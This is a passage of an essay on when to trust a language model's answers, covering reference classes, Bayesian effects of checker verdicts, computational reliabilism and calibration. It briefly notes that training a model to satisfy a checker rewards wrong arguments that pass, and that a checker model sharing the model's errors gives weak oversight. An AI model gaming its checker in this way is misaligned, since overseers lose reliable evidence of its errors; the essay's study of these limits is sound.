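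Choosing the narrowest type does not help. If the type includes only processes with exactly the same causes and the same resulting belief, then any process that leads to a mathematical truth is perfectly reliable, and Nelson's confused reasoning would justify his belief. Conee and Feldman also imagine two people who recognise an elm from the notches on a leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like, whereas Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he considers the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that number of notches, the narrow process is reliable for both men. Jones resembles a model whose shortcut happens to work on every question in a test.

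In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Lyons identifies the process by the mental procedure that produced the belief and the factors that affect how the procedure works, such as lighting. For a language model, those factors might include the length and wording of the problem. But researchers would also have to know which procedure the model used, which they usually know only in part. Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because people sometimes justify a belief by citing the reliability of their own reasoning. Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013).

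Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many reference classes, which can give it different probabilities. Suppose one in 20 of the problems in a test has nested conditions ("if A, then if B, then C"), and a model is right on 60% of those and about 97% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but someone with a question about nested conditions should start from 60%. The drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy on the longest reworded queues shows that real differences can be just as large.

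Reichenbach equated the probability of a single case with the statistics for a suitable class. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a doctor who knows only that Eric has jaundice and would estimate his chance of hepatitis from its frequency among patients with jaundice. A narrower class is usually more relevant but contains fewer cases, and a class containing only the user's exact question has no past results. If the test has 1,000 problems, 50 of them with nested conditions, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for the overall score but about 14 points for the nested problems.

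Nobody can measure the probability that a single answer is right, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains how to show that a set of such probabilities is wrong. If a forecaster gives every answer a 95% chance of being right and only 60% of a large class turn out to be right, the forecasts for that class must be too high on average. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the choice of class is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the classes that interest them. That works if they know which classes matter, but a user may not suspect that the model is weak on nested conditions, so testers need ways to sort questions by what they require, as the ADeLe ratings do.

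### Combining the record with a check

Suppose a checker passes 98% of correct arguments and 30% of incorrect ones. If p is the probability that an argument is correct before the check, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass as

P(correct | pass) = 0.98p / (0.98p + 0.30(1 − p)).

With p = 0.95, this is 0.931/0.946, or about 98%. With p = 0.60, it is 0.588/0.708, or about 83%. When the checker gives the same verdict, the answer is therefore about ten times as likely to be wrong if the problem has nested conditions. The last column of the table assumes that the checker shares half of the model's errors.

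| Chance of being correct before the check | After a pass | After a rejection | After a pass, if the checker shares half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4% | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 69.7% |

A rejection is also less reliable in the class with the 95% record. About one rejected argument in three there is correct, so the user should recheck a rejected argument before discarding it. In the class with the 60% record, a rejected argument is almost certainly wrong.

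The model's record matters less as the check gets stricter. For a pass to be as reassuring on nested conditions as on problems in general, the checker would have to pass no more than about 2.4% of incorrect arguments. A program that verifies formal proofs passes almost none, so the model's record hardly matters once a proof has passed. If the check is weak or the user cannot check the argument at all, the user has to rely almost entirely on the record.

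These calculations assume that the checker passes 30% of this model's incorrect arguments on this kind of problem. That may be false if the checker is another language model trained on similar text, since both might misread nested conditions in the same way. Suppose the checker shares half of the model's errors and passes those arguments 98% of the time, as it does correct ones, but passes 30% of the other incorrect arguments. It then passes 64% of all incorrect arguments (0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 30%), and a pass raises the probability that an answer on nested conditions is correct only from 60% to about 70%. If the checker shares all the model's errors, a pass leaves the probability at 60%.

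Repeating the check has the same limitation. A second checker with the same pass rates would raise the 83% to 94% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but it would add nothing if it always gave the same verdict. Using a model to check its own work may still help. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected a step in isolation that it had used in one of its own proofs. A tester should therefore measure how often the checker passes the model's incorrect arguments, separately for each kind of problem. Training the model to satisfy the checker can raise that rate, because the training rewards any argument that passes, including a wrong one.

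### Trusting computations that nobody can follow

Scientists already rely on computations with too many steps for anyone to inspect. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism to explain how this reliance can be justified. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably gives trustworthy results. Unlike Goldman's theory, theirs also requires that researchers who trust a method of establishing reliability have reasons for doing so.

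Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program correctly implements its mathematical model, while validation compares its results with the world. Robustness analysis looks for results that differently built models agree on. Agreement is good evidence only if the models differ enough. It is doubtful that language models do, because models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong.

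In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make a program reliable in the required sense. His example is a 2016 program by Wu and Zhang that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other. Durán argues that this score gives nobody a reason to believe that a person the program labels a criminal is one, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and the program has no connection with established knowledge about criminality.

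Wu and Zhang's result is also a poor guide to performance outside their sample. About 40% of the people in it had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. If only 1% of the population were criminals, even a program that was right about 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals would be wrong about 84% of the people it flagged. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* has a similar example, in which a program that never diagnoses a disease that 2% of patients have is right about 98% of patients but misses everyone who has the disease.

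A system can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best diagnoses in South Korea and Denmark. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full set of possible inputs, so reliabilists should not measure reliability over the full set. This fits the practice of testing a model on the kinds of problem it will face, but a user's question may fall outside the tested range without any obvious sign.

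The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that a single serious error can be grounds for no longer calling a program reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, a program for identifying suspects might have an excellent record and then identify an innocent person. In reply, Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, traces such errors to an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator of reliability and proposes conditions for revising one's trust. Part of the disagreement may be about how much harm an error does, since a 2% risk of error may be acceptable in a film recommendation but not in a criminal conviction. A single serious error can also reveal a class of cases in which the program usually fails, and then the overall record was the wrong one to use for those cases.

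Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether anyone can establish a machine's reliability without considering its internal features, and whether opacity hides its errors. These concerns apply to language models, because a good score may depend on a shortcut that can be seen only by examining the model's internals. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems, and treats reliability as a defeasible reason to use an output, one that other evidence can override. A user who finds a false step in a model's argument should therefore stop relying on that argument, even if the model is right 95% of the time.

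### Does the model know which answers are weak?

A user could avoid choosing a reference class if the model's confidence scores indicated which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Good calibration is not enough for this. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but its confidence would be the same for nested conditions as for everything else. To find this fault, a tester has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each kind of problem.

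Even a model that knew its success rate on each kind of problem would be highly confident in many of its wrong answers. If it reported 60% confidence on problems with nested conditions and 97% on all others, three-fifths of its errors would still have 97% confidence, because the other problems are so much more common. To identify those errors, it would have to detect what had gone wrong in each answer.

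Early evidence was mixed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could often estimate whether their own answers were true. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, where users most need them. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that models tended to be overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. More capable models did better, but all the methods tested had trouble with difficult tasks, such as those requiring professional knowledge.

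The models in both studies are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about how well current models recognise their own errors. In a more recent experiment by Kim and colleagues, a change of procedure made small models' calibration worse, which suggests that testers should measure calibration under the conditions in which people will use the model.

A model that states its confidence is in effect checking its own work, so stated confidence is least useful for errors that the model also makes when checking. A model that misunderstands nested conditions may be confident in a wrong answer because the answer follows from its misunderstanding. Asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree has a similar weakness, because if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the agreement will look like a reason for confidence.
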